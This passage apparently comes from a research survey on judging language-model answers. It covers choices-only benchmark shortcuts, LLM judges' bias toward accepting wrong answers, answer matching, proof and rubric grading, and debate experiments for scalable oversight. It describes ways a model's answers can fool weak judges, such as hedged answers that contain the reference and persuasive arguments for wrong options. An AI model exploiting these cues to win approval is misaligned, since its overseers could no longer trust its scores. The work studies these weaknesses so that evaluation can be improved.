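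The pairs included 500 in which one reply was deliberately bad, which made the overall recovery look better. In the main benchmark, adding such replies raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference from 0.47 to 0.82, and recovery from 21% to 67%, without any change in the judge. An easy distractor inflates a multiple-choice score in the same way.

The coarse scale probably doesn't fully explain the accuracy lost to ties. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge score each reply five times and averaged the results, which reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Seeing the replies side by side may therefore help the judge notice differences it misses when reading them one at a time, although the averaging test used four replies per prompt and the pairwise test only two.

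Pairwise judging can also do worse than separate scoring. When Landesberg had a judge compare all six pairs among four replies and used the results to pick a winner, recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used at least twice as much text. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is far from its 21% in the main benchmark, so it is hard to know how much to rely on the smaller test. The large test supports pairwise judging for choosing between two answers, but the evidence for longer lists is mixed.

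### What the options give away

A list of options shows the solver what form the answer takes. If the options are planets, the solver knows that "probably one of the gas giants" is not specific enough. If they are numbers, the solver can see the units and the precision, and may be able to work backwards. Someone who cannot solve x³ + x = 130 can try the options 4, 5, 6 and 7 and find that 5 is correct, because 125 + 5 = 130.

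Chandak and colleagues measured how much this kind of help matters on hard problems from MATH. They compared whether a small version of Qwen2.5 picked the right option with whether it solved the same problem when it saw no options. Agreement between the two verdicts, measured by Scott's π, was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In 85% of the mismatches, the model had picked the right option but had not solved the problem without the options.

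Working backwards at least uses the question. Other strategies don't, and the best-known examples come from TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. Its original multiple-choice version offered one correct answer and several incorrect ones. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory answer 79.6% of these questions while the question itself was hidden. (TurnTrout is the online name of the researcher Alex Turner.)

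The tree combines two rules. The first, elimination, rules out any two options that mean the same thing, since only one option is correct. In a question about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", the options include smoking weed and smoking marijuana, so a solver can rule out both without having heard the song. The second, the odd-one-out rule, picks the option that differs most from the others. If five of six options name something that will happen to a person who stares at his reflection in a lake, and the sixth is that nothing will happen, the rule picks the sixth.

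On a sample of 256 questions, random guessing would score 22% and the odd-one-out rule alone would score 73%. A working version of the tree, with Gemini 1.5 Pro applying both rules, scored 67%. GPT-4, which was given the questions, had scored 60% at its release. Both rules failed on only 37 of the questions.

The weakness came from reusing answers written for another purpose. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, TruthfulQA's creators designed the benchmark for free answers and wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of each other, so that a grader would recognise a correct or incorrect answer in different wordings. They originally scored the multiple-choice version by computing the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so the model never saw the options side by side and could not pick the odd one out. The shortcut became available when other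 researchers started showing models the whole list.

The creators replaced the list with a choice between one correct and one incorrect answer, matching the two in length and format where they could. They also compared old and new scores to see whether models had been using the odd-one-out rule. Nearly all the models did better with two options, so the creators concluded that the extra options had not clearly helped. This is weak evidence, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and about 69% on the original lists. Models could therefore have used the odd-one-out rule moderately and still have scored higher on the new version.

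The new version has its own surface clues to which answer is true. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) computed six features of each answer, such as its length, the number of negations and the amount of hedging. Using only these features, a simple statistical classifier distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Negation mattered most. According to the project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The benchmark is about misconceptions, and the truthful reply to a question based on one is often "no".

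The same six features reach an even higher AUROC, 0.973, on HaluEval QA, which tests whether a judge can spot made-up answers. The made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a judge could do very well on this test by counting words.

### Answering without the question

Researchers measure such giveaways by choices-only accuracy, the score of a solver that sees the options but not the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) prompted four language models with only the options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models beat a solver that always gives the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that memorised test questions alone explained these results.

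Chandak and colleagues went further and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. If a benchmark came with a training set, they trained on that. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test set and tested on the other half. The last column of the table shows their results after the correction for guessing.

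| Benchmark | Chance level | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The fine-tuning mattered. When Chandak and colleagues merely prompted the same model with the options from MMLU-Pro, it scored 23%.

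The fine-tuned solver that reached 83% accuracy on TruthfulQA may have used factual knowledge as well as superficial cues. Many of the benchmark's answers are full sentences, such as a statement that water cannot turn into wine, and a model that knows the facts can judge them without seeing the question. The classifier of Namjoo and colleagues had no access to meaning, so its 68.9% accuracy is better evidence of how well the style of an answer predicts whether it is correct. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the classifier labelled single answers, while the solver chose between two.

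### Why more and better distractors did not help

MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU, and used GPT-4 Turbo to write additional distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. Yet accuracy from the options alone, without the question, rose slightly, from 39% to 41%.

Extra options don't help if the solver can recognise them, and authorship is a likely cue. Exam writers wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote most of the distractors, so any difference in style helps to distinguish right from wrong. A solver that could recognise all six added options would be back to choosing among four, and on MMLU's four options it is possible to score 39% without the question. This is only an inference from the scores, and not all MMLU-Pro questions come from MMLU, but another result supports it. Chandak and colleagues also tested a replica of MMLU in which a language model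 had written both the questions and the options, and choices-only accuracy was 61%.

Another remedy is to remove the questions that a solver can answer from the options alone. GoldenSwag is an attempt to do this for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage. Models prompted with only the options do worse on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, than on the full set. After fine-tuning, however, the options-only solver scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

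Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested the same remedy on 11,990 exam questions for Ukrainian judges, each with four options. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to answer each question eight times, seeing only the options, in random order. It was right 38.3% of the time and got 1,419 questions right in all eight attempts, where guessing would produce almost none. Ovcharov then dropped every question that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.6, which was not used to filter the questions, still answered 51.5% of them correctly from the options alone.

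Option length is a weak clue in these exams, since always choosing the longest option scores only 27.8%. Searching for the options in the text of Ukrainian legislation does worse than chance. Legal knowledge does seem to help. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the options include carrying out "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". The civil code uses the word "minor", so a solver that knows the code can spot the genuine phrase without reading the question. A stronger model knows more law, which would explain why a filter based on a weaker model didn't stop it from answering this way.

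Rewriting the distractors didn't work either, because it pushed the score down to 16.8%, and a score reliably below chance is a giveaway too.

LEXam was the only legal benchmark in the study on which models scored at chance when they saw the options without the question. Its options, such as "i and iii", refer to numbered statements in the question and mean nothing without it. This suggests a way to write questions that cannot be answered from the options alone, but the solver still benefits from knowing that one of the listed combinations is right.

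Namjoo and colleagues took a narrower approach to cleaning TruthfulQA. They repeatedly removed the pairs that contributed most to the difference in style, and kept 476 of the 790. The AUROC of their six features fell from 0.715 to 0.528, while the ranking of 14 models stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.915. The six features no longer help much, but given what happened with GoldenSwag and the Ukrainian exams, a trained language model may find others that do.

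### Guesses that use the subject matter

A solver that sees only the options may still use the knowledge that the question was meant to test. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list containing a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A solver might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It might instead notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and pick the soda can for that reason. Both methods give the correct answer, but the second shows some knowledge of recycling.

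Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, looked for such strategies in the written reasoning of language models. All twelve of their models did well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science questions. The researchers classified 180 samples of this reasoning by hand. Some models relied on trivial cues, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to reconstruct the question. When a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of successful cases and 9% of unsuccessful ones. Trivial cues were more common in the unsuccessful cases.

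Written reasoning may not show how a model arrived at its answer. The researchers found that GPT-5 could predict more than 90% of the answers from the reasoning, but this shows only that the two are consistent. Changing one of the questions gave more direct evidence. The question asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, chose the car engine because it was the only object that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

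### The order of the options

Uneven placement of the correct answers can also inflate a choices-only score. In the Ukrainian exams, option A is correct 28.9% of the time. On the filtered set, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the question, but it answered A on 92% of the items, which accounts for its score.

Ovcharov separates a habit of picking certain positions from use of the options' content by presenting every question four times, with the correct answer in each position once. A solver that always answers A then scores exactly 25%, whatever the original answer key, and any solver that ignores the options' content scores 25% on average. Four of eighteen models still gained a lot from the options, with GPT-5.6 scoring 26.5 points above chance and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24. The other fourteen gained at most about 3 points.

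Position habits also affect judges that compare two answers. In the signal detection model, a preference for the first answer works like a bonus b added to its score. If the right answer comes first half the time, accuracy becomes the average of Φ((d′ + b)/√2) and Φ((d′ − b)/√2). With d′ = 1, a bonus of b = 1 lowers accuracy from 76% to 71%. Experimenters can detect the habit by showing each pair in both orders and checking whether the judge picks a different answer.

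### Having a shortcut and using it

A model that can answer correctly from the options alone may still use the question when it sees it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options but have different answers. In their example, the options are the sun and the rain, and each is correct once. A model that ignores the question will choose the same option both times and get exactly one right, so no pattern in the options can raise its score above 50%.

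Balepur and Rudinger drew 820 such paired questions from six sets of common-sense questions. Twelve language models had often beaten chance on the original sets without seeing the questions. When the models could see the questions, they ranked almost the same on the paired questions as on the originals. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models' high ranks didn't come from shortcuts.

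This is good evidence about rankings but weaker evidence about scores. If all the models gained a few points from shortcuts, their ranking would stay the same but every score would be too high. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and Ovcharov's results suggest that stronger models can extract more from the options. A stable ranking across two multiple-choice tests also doesn't guarantee the same ranking without options. Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank when they had to answer MMLU-Pro and GPQA questions without being given options.

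Choices-only accuracy therefore limits what a multiple-choice score can show. Chandak and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on how many questions a solver could answer without reading them, since another classifier might find cues that theirs missed. For two options, the best possible accuracy without the question is (1 + T)/2, where T is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the option texts alone reveal whether the right answer comes first or second. The 83% choices-only accuracy on TruthfulQA implies that T is at least about 0.66.

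None of this measures how much a given judge relied on the options when it also had the question. A judge that scores 85% on TruthfulQA's pairs might have used the shortcuts constantly or not at all. To find out, an experimenter has to keep the options and change the question, as Balepur and Rudinger did, or remove the options.

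## Judging a freely written answer, with and without a reference answer

Without options, the judge has no guarantee that it is seeing a right answer, and it has nothing to compare the answer with. A reference answer can make up for much of what is missing. Chandak and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps on hard problems from MATH, whose answers a program can check.

A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered the problems without being given any options. Matchers then graded its answers using the reference answer, and judges graded them without it. The researchers also gave Qwen the same problems in three multiple-choice formats, to test whether passing a multiple-choice test shows that a model can solve the problem without options. In the first format, it was given all the options. In the second, it had to accept or reject each option separately. In the third, called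 cloze, it was given only the question, and the researchers counted the option it assigned the highest probability as its choice.

Because raw agreement would flatter a grader that approves everything, Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of answers on which the grader's verdict matches the ground truth. If m is the average of the share of answers the grader marks correct and the share that are actually correct, then Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)². If a model is right 70% of the time and the grader marks every answer correct, m is 0.85, Pₑ is 0.745 and π is about −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

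| Grader or test | What it sees | Scott's π |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher, 671 billion parameters | Qwen's answer and the reference | 0.98 |
| Matcher, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen's answer and the reference | 0.97 |
| Judge, 671 billion parameters | Qwen's answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen verifying options | one option at a time | 0.43 |
| Qwen on ordinary multiple choice | all the options | 0.26 |
| Qwen on cloze | no options | 0.07 |

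The small matcher, which had the reference answer, did far better than a judge that had about 400 times as many parameters but no reference. The large model reached 0.98 when it also had the reference, so size hardly mattered once both models had it.

Verification put Qwen's accuracy at about 50%, almost the same as the matcher's 52%. At those accuracies, however, a π of 0.43 means that the two methods' verdicts agreed on only about 72% of the problems. Verification marked Qwen as failing many problems it could solve and as passing nearly as many that it couldn't, so the errors mostly cancelled out in the average.

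### Answers in words, and who gets approved wrongly

To get ground truth for answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses to MMLU-Pro questions and about 800 to GPQA questions. They kept only the questions that both considered specific and uniquely answerable. Matchers, which compare a response with a reference answer, agreed with the human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with each other, even when the matcher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Judges without the reference agreed less well with the human graders, and multiple choice agreed least.

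The comparison somewhat favours the matchers. The two human graders were not experts in every field, so they also compared each response with the reference. If a reference is wrong, the graders and the matcher make the same mistake, and a judge that detects the error loses marks for disagreeing with them.

On GPQA, scores dropped by over 20% when the options were removed, and the best model reached 60%. Many of the free answers were therefore wrong, and judges tended to accept them. Chandak and colleagues examined the errors that two strong judges, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, made without the reference answer, and more than 80% were false positives. If half of the answers are wrong, an 80% share means that the judge accepts a wrong answer four times as often as it rejects a right one. Lin and colleagues found the same tendency in their eleven judges. A judge that cannot solve the problem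 must rely mostly on how convincing the answer looks, which is one reason researchers add critics to help it.

A judge's leaning toward accepting or rejecting answers depends on the prompt and the model, at least when the judge has the reference answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models grade 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The judges saw the reference answer and gave a yes/no verdict. With a short prompt, false acceptances made up 81% of their errors. With a long prompt that included detailed instructions and examples, the share fell to 52%, while accuracy hardly changed. In signal detection terms, the longer prompt raised the cutoff for accepting an answer. The choice of model mattered even more. On the questions where nearly all the judges agreed, every error by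 GPT-5.5 was a false rejection and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false acceptance.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort as judges and found an average accuracy of 96.5%. This figure partly reflects how they defined the ground truth, which was the majority verdict whenever at least 90% of the judges agreed. All the judges agreed on 429 items, so each scored 100% on those by definition. Each judge's errors, about 21 on average, were therefore all among the other 171 items, where accuracy was about 88%. This method cannot detect an error that all the judges made.

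### What answer matching takes for granted

Matching a response to a reference requires a single correct answer or a complete list of correct answers. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a network in which the shortest route between two nodes has a given length. Suppose the length is three links and the reference is the chain A–B–C–D. A response that adds a dead-end branch at B is just as correct, but it doesn't match. The judge is better off without the reference here, because a program can check either network by finding the shortest route, which is much easier than comparing the structures of two large networks. The same is true when the answer is a computer program that the judge can run on test inputs.

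Using a reference answer also requires somebody to know the answer already. This isn't a problem for a benchmark, because its author writes the answers first. But if astronomers ask a model which of several newly discovered planets has the shortest day, they have no reference to compare its answer with. Scalable oversight is mainly concerned with cases like this, so a high score at matching answers to a reference doesn't show that a supervisor could judge the same answers without one.

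A third condition is that the question makes sense without its options. A language model first removed more than half of MMLU-Pro's questions for failing this condition. People then checked 800 of the remaining questions, and 493 passed. If the rest passed at a similar rate, fewer than three in ten of the original questions would survive. Law, psychology and history lost many questions, while subjects with numerical answers lost few. Matching therefore works best for the kinds of question that were already easiest to score, such as those with numerical answers.

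Matching also requires that the model not be trying to fool the matcher. A response such as "Jupiter, though some measurements favour Saturn" contains the reference, and a lenient matcher might accept it. Chandak and colleagues did not test responses that were vague or gave several answers. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside matching scores, so that a model that does well only under matching raises suspicion. A model that has to pick one letter can't hedge, though it can take other shortcuts, such as answering from the options alone.

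### Right answers with wrong proofs

Chandak and colleagues say that matching doesn't suit translation, summarisation, theorem proving or coding. Two good summaries of a report may share hardly a sentence, while a summary that copies the reference except for one wrong figure may be worse than either. Many competition problems ask for a proof and also have a final answer that a machine can match, so they are useful for testing how much matching the final answer leaves unchecked.

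*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs written by six language models. Thirteen former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or the last stages of national selection for it marked each proof correct or incorrect. For 112 problems with a final answer, the researchers checked the reasoning only in solutions whose final answer was right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had similar final-answer accuracy, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

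The models said they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote all but five of those. A judge of freely written answers therefore has to find most failures itself.

Two graders independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each errs with probability p and their errors are independent, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p of about 5%. But most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and an error that one expert misses is probably easier for another to miss too, so the true error rate may be higher than 5%.

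On a test set of 292 proofs, OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 agreed only 61.4% of the time, less than the 64% a judge would have scored by rejecting every proof, since 36% were correct. Every judge except Qwen3 was worse at grading its own proofs than those of other models, and o3's agreement fell to 76.9% on its own proofs.

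Giving the judges the official solution barely helped. GPT-5 lost 0.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.7 and o3 gained 2.8. Dekoninck and colleagues found none of the gains significant. An official answer helps much more when judging short answers, probably because a valid proof need not resemble the official one.

Proofs are also expensive to judge at scale. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of how well models write proofs, reports trying cheaper judge models such as Grok 4.1 Fast. These judges were either too inaccurate or biased towards certain models' proofs, and frontier judges cost too much, so the researchers went back to problems with final answers.

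### Partial credit

The US Mathematical Olympiad scores each proof from 0 to 7 rather than as right or wrong. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad and inserted errors, each meant to lower the score by a particular number of points. Experts and 14 language models graded the resulting 48 proofs.

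A measure of agreement on such a scale needs to count a 6 given in place of a 7 as a small error and a 0 in place of a 7 as a large one. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does this by giving a difference of d points the weight d²/49, adding up the weights of all the disagreements, and dividing by the total expected by chance. QWK is 1 minus this ratio, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

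The two experts' grades had a QWK of 0.76, though they matched exactly on only 58% of the proofs. The best model reached 0.53 when it saw only the problem and the proof. With the official solution and the marking scheme, all the models stayed below 0.70, which some researchers treat as the minimum for automated scoring. A few small models did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow the official solution. The set is small, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make by themselves.

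A reference answer or marking scheme seems to matter more for partial credit than for a yes/no verdict. A judge needs to find only one fatal error to reject a proof. To give it 2 points out of 7, the judge must also know how far the attempt got, which requires a solution path to compare it with. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a judge with neither a reference nor a marking scheme gave weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) 1.7 points too much on average. It gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than a judge that had the extra material. In 80% of the 20 largest disagreements, the proof was polished but contained a fundamental logical error.

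*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, describes an extreme form of this leniency. The judges were reluctant to give zero to any coherent answer, even one irrelevant to the problem. They also penalised solvers who pointed out a problem's false premise, and rewarded invented proofs of impossible theorems. These errors cannot occur with a multiple-choice question that is guaranteed to have a right answer.

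Bringing back fixed options can improve the grades. Ospanov and colleagues' method, MABGrader, treats the eight possible grades as options. A model writes a justification for each, then scores how fair the justification seems, returning more often to the grades that look promising or that it has tried least. This raised the QWK of Gemini 3 Pro from at most 0.50 under the other methods to 0.63, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from at most 0.41 to 0.57. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, it only equalled the best alternative, at 0.66. The right grade is always among the eight options, but the justifications refer to the official solution and marking scheme, so the method doesn't work for problems that have no written solution.

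### Rubrics

A rubric divides the judgment of a long answer into smaller questions. In the usual form, described in *ExecRubrics* (2026), each criterion has a number of points. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the sum of all the positive points in the rubric.

The page on why Jupiter's day is shorter than Earth's could have a rubric like this:

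- 5 points if it explains that a shrinking body spins faster
- 4 points if it says what slowed the young Jupiter down
- 3 points if it mentions the Moon's effect on Earth's day
- −5 points if it claims that Jupiter spins fast because it is far from the Sun

A page that meets only the first and third criteria gets 8 of 12 points, or 67%. If it also makes the claim about the Sun, it gets 3 of 12, or 25%.

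Each of these questions has a yes/no answer, so the judge no longer has to decide how good the page is as a whole. According to a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), HealthBench grades medical conversations against 48,562 criteria written by physicians. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts limited each criterion to one aspect of the answer and gave it a weight between −10 and 10. One criterion with a negative weight penalises a response for discussing an irrelevant section of US tax law.

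The rubric replaces the reference answer, but someone still has to know what a good answer contains to write it. It also misses whatever its writer didn't foresee. If the page claims that Jupiter's magnetic field sped the planet up, the reverse of Batygin's proposal, the score stays at 67%. PRBench's rubrics deliberately cover only the core elements of a sufficient answer. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) started with a five-item rubric for research proposals and refined it using experts' margin comments. The refined rubric covered finer points that the first one lacked, but in some subjects the refinement also added excessive or inappropriate criteria.

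Adding up points treats the criteria as independent, which is wrong when later steps of an argument depend on earlier ones. If step 2 of a proof is false, correct algebra in steps 3 to 9 may prove nothing, but a simple sum would still give it points. For the errors they planted, Ospanov and colleagues dealt with this by deducting more for a gap in a fundamental step, because such a gap also loses points on other criteria.

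### Yes/no verdicts and graded scales

*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, compared yes-or-no judgments with three-level grades, which allowed partial credit, on 2,593 criteria. The macro-F1 between model judges and people was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes or no and 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels. The researchers concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell answers apart.

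Part of this gap comes from arithmetic, because a judge that always gives the same verdict cannot exceed a macro-F1 of 0.5 with two classes or 0.33 with three. Fewer levels also leave fewer ways to disagree. A judge that says "partly met" where a person says "met" is wrong on a three-level scale but may be right on a two-level one. Higher agreement on yes/no verdicts therefore doesn't show that the judge understood the answer better, and removing partial credit may have lost information.

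*Autorubric* (2026) found a similar gap on a different benchmark. Its judge matched the human grade exactly on 44% of the graded criteria and 87% of the factual ones, though it was within one level on 87% of the graded criteria. The graded criteria also covered different qualities from the factual ones, and the paper concludes that its data don't support yes/no criteria as a universal default.

In the largest recent comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested several judges on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from nine sets with human labels. On the two sets with only yes/no criteria, accuracy ranged from 70% to 81%. On the seven graded sets, the judges' grades exactly matched the human grades 13% to 72% of the time. This comparison has the same limitation, because the graded sets also differ from the yes/no sets in subject and in who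 labelled them.

On graded criteria, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels on all seven sets. For one set of chatbot replies, the average QWK was 0.66 among one group of judges and 0.31 between those judges and the labels. Always giving the same grade matched the human label on 60% of these replies, more often than any of the three main language-model judges did. Averaging several judges would not remove an error they share.

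Human grades are also less definite than they look. In a set of essays by English learners, 47% of the average human grades fell exactly halfway between two levels. One judge was 0.46 levels too strict if the researchers rounded these grades up, and almost exactly right if they rounded them down.

The choice of rating scale can also affect the results. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked models to rate the toxicity of sentences on different scales, then converted the ratings to a common 1-to-7 range. Changing the scale alone moved a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points. Most of this came from the scale running from −3 to 3, probably because models read zero as "neutral" and not as the midpoint. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numerical scales, none of them yes/no, and found that people and models agreed most closely on the 0-to-5 scale. In *Diagnosing the Reliability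 of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), judges were modestly more reliable with five points than with three, but seven points brought no consistent further gain.

These studies all measure agreement, but Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether the verdicts are useful for choosing between answers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then selected one. It either marked each proof right or wrong and took any that passed, scored each from 0 to 7 and took the highest, or compared them in pairs as in a tournament. A single proof was correct 26% of the time. Selecting by yes/no verdicts or by scores raised this to about 36%, and neither method improved with more than five proofs. The best tournament reached 47%. In Landesberg's small test with four chatbot replies, however, pairwise comparison did worse than separate scores, so the better method may depend on the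 kind of work being judged.

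## Debates over two fixed answers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who couldn't settle it alone decides which is right. The proposal rests on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so telling the truth should be the best way to win. Most experiments testing this have used questions with two fixed answers.

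### The standard experiment

The usual source of questions is QuALITY, the multiple-choice test on long passages. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe a version that closely follows earlier experiments:

1. The experimenters take a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words) and keep the right answer and one wrong answer.
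2. Two copies of a strong model, called Alice and Bob, receive the question, both answers and the story. The experimenters tell one to defend the right answer and the other to defend the wrong one.
3. In each of three rounds, both models write up to 150 words at the same time, so each sees only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. They can quote the story, and a program marks a quotation as verified if it finds the same words in the text.
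4. A judge, usually a weaker model, reads the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story, and picks an answer.

The experimenters then compare the judge's choice with the answer key. They hide the story from the judge to create a disadvantage they can control. This disadvantage stands in for the gap between a very capable system and its human supervisor, which nobody can yet reproduce directly.

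### What the two options supply

Suppose a question asks why a captain turns his ship back, and the two options are that fuel is low and that he wants to rescue a colleague. Since one of them is right, any good argument against one is also an argument for the other. If a model had instead written "fuel is low" as a free answer, a debater who refuted it would show the judge that the answer was wrong, but not what the right answer was.

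The format also guarantees that one debater argues for the correct answer. The judge doesn't have to think of the rescue itself, because a strong model makes the best case it can for it, with quotations. A free-form answer has no such advocate. The model that wrote it may have missed the rescue, and a second model from the same family may well have missed it too. The closest replacement is a critic that looks for faults in the answer, but it may overlook the fault or object to something correct.

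The judge only has to say which of two cases is stronger, so it doesn't need a cutoff for how strong a case must be, as it would with a single free-form answer.

A judge that guesses at random between two answers scores 50% on average, so a score reliably above that shows that the judge already knew something or learned it from the debate. With free-form answers, the chance level isn't fixed, because it depends on how often the model is right.

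### From one reading test to nine tasks

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran early debate experiments on QuALITY in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found a benefit with strong human debaters. Judges who couldn't see the passage were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

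Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debates between two models helped judges choose the correct answer. Model judges that hadn't read the story were right 48% of the time without help, about the same as guessing, and 76% of the time after a debate. Human judges went from 60% to 88%. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. A more persuasive consultant, which argues for one answer without an opponent, made them less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whether its answer was right or wrong.

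Some of this gain may have little to do with arguing, and perhaps the judges mostly needed someone to find the relevant passages. Kenton and colleagues point out that judges in Khan and colleagues' results seem to have done better with the verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and that extra rounds didn't help.

Kenton and colleagues asked whether debate also helps a judge that is less able rather than less informed. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and turned every question into a choice between two answers. For the ordinary multiple-choice sets, they kept the right option and a random wrong one. For school maths problems, a model wrote 32 programs per problem, and they kept one that produced the known answer and one that didn't. For logic puzzles, they made the wrong answer by negating statements in the correct chain of reasoning. All of these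 methods require a known correct answer.

Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models judged, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Judges did better with debate than with randomly assigned consultancy on every type of task. When the debaters had an article that the judges lacked, every judge except Gemma 7B also did better with debate than unaided. Judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

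The results were much less encouraging when the judge and debaters had the same information. GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma did better without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, was less accurate after a debate than before one. These models are old now, but the pattern suggests that much of the early success came from giving the debaters a story the judge could not see.

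The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In 6 of the 12 about TruthfulQA, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading under which its answer was right. An answer key determines which answer counts as correct even when the question is ambiguous, whereas someone judging free answers has to decide which readings are acceptable.

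### Consultants with an assigned or a chosen answer

In Michael and colleagues' version of consultancy, the experimenter assigns the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. This setup simulates a bad case of training on human feedback, in which the human can't tell right answers from wrong ones and rewards whatever sounds convincing.

The objection to this baseline is that it is too easy to beat. Suppose the judge believes a consultant who is right with probability t and one who is wrong with probability f, and a share q of consultants are right. The judge's accuracy is then

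qt + (1 − q)(1 − f).

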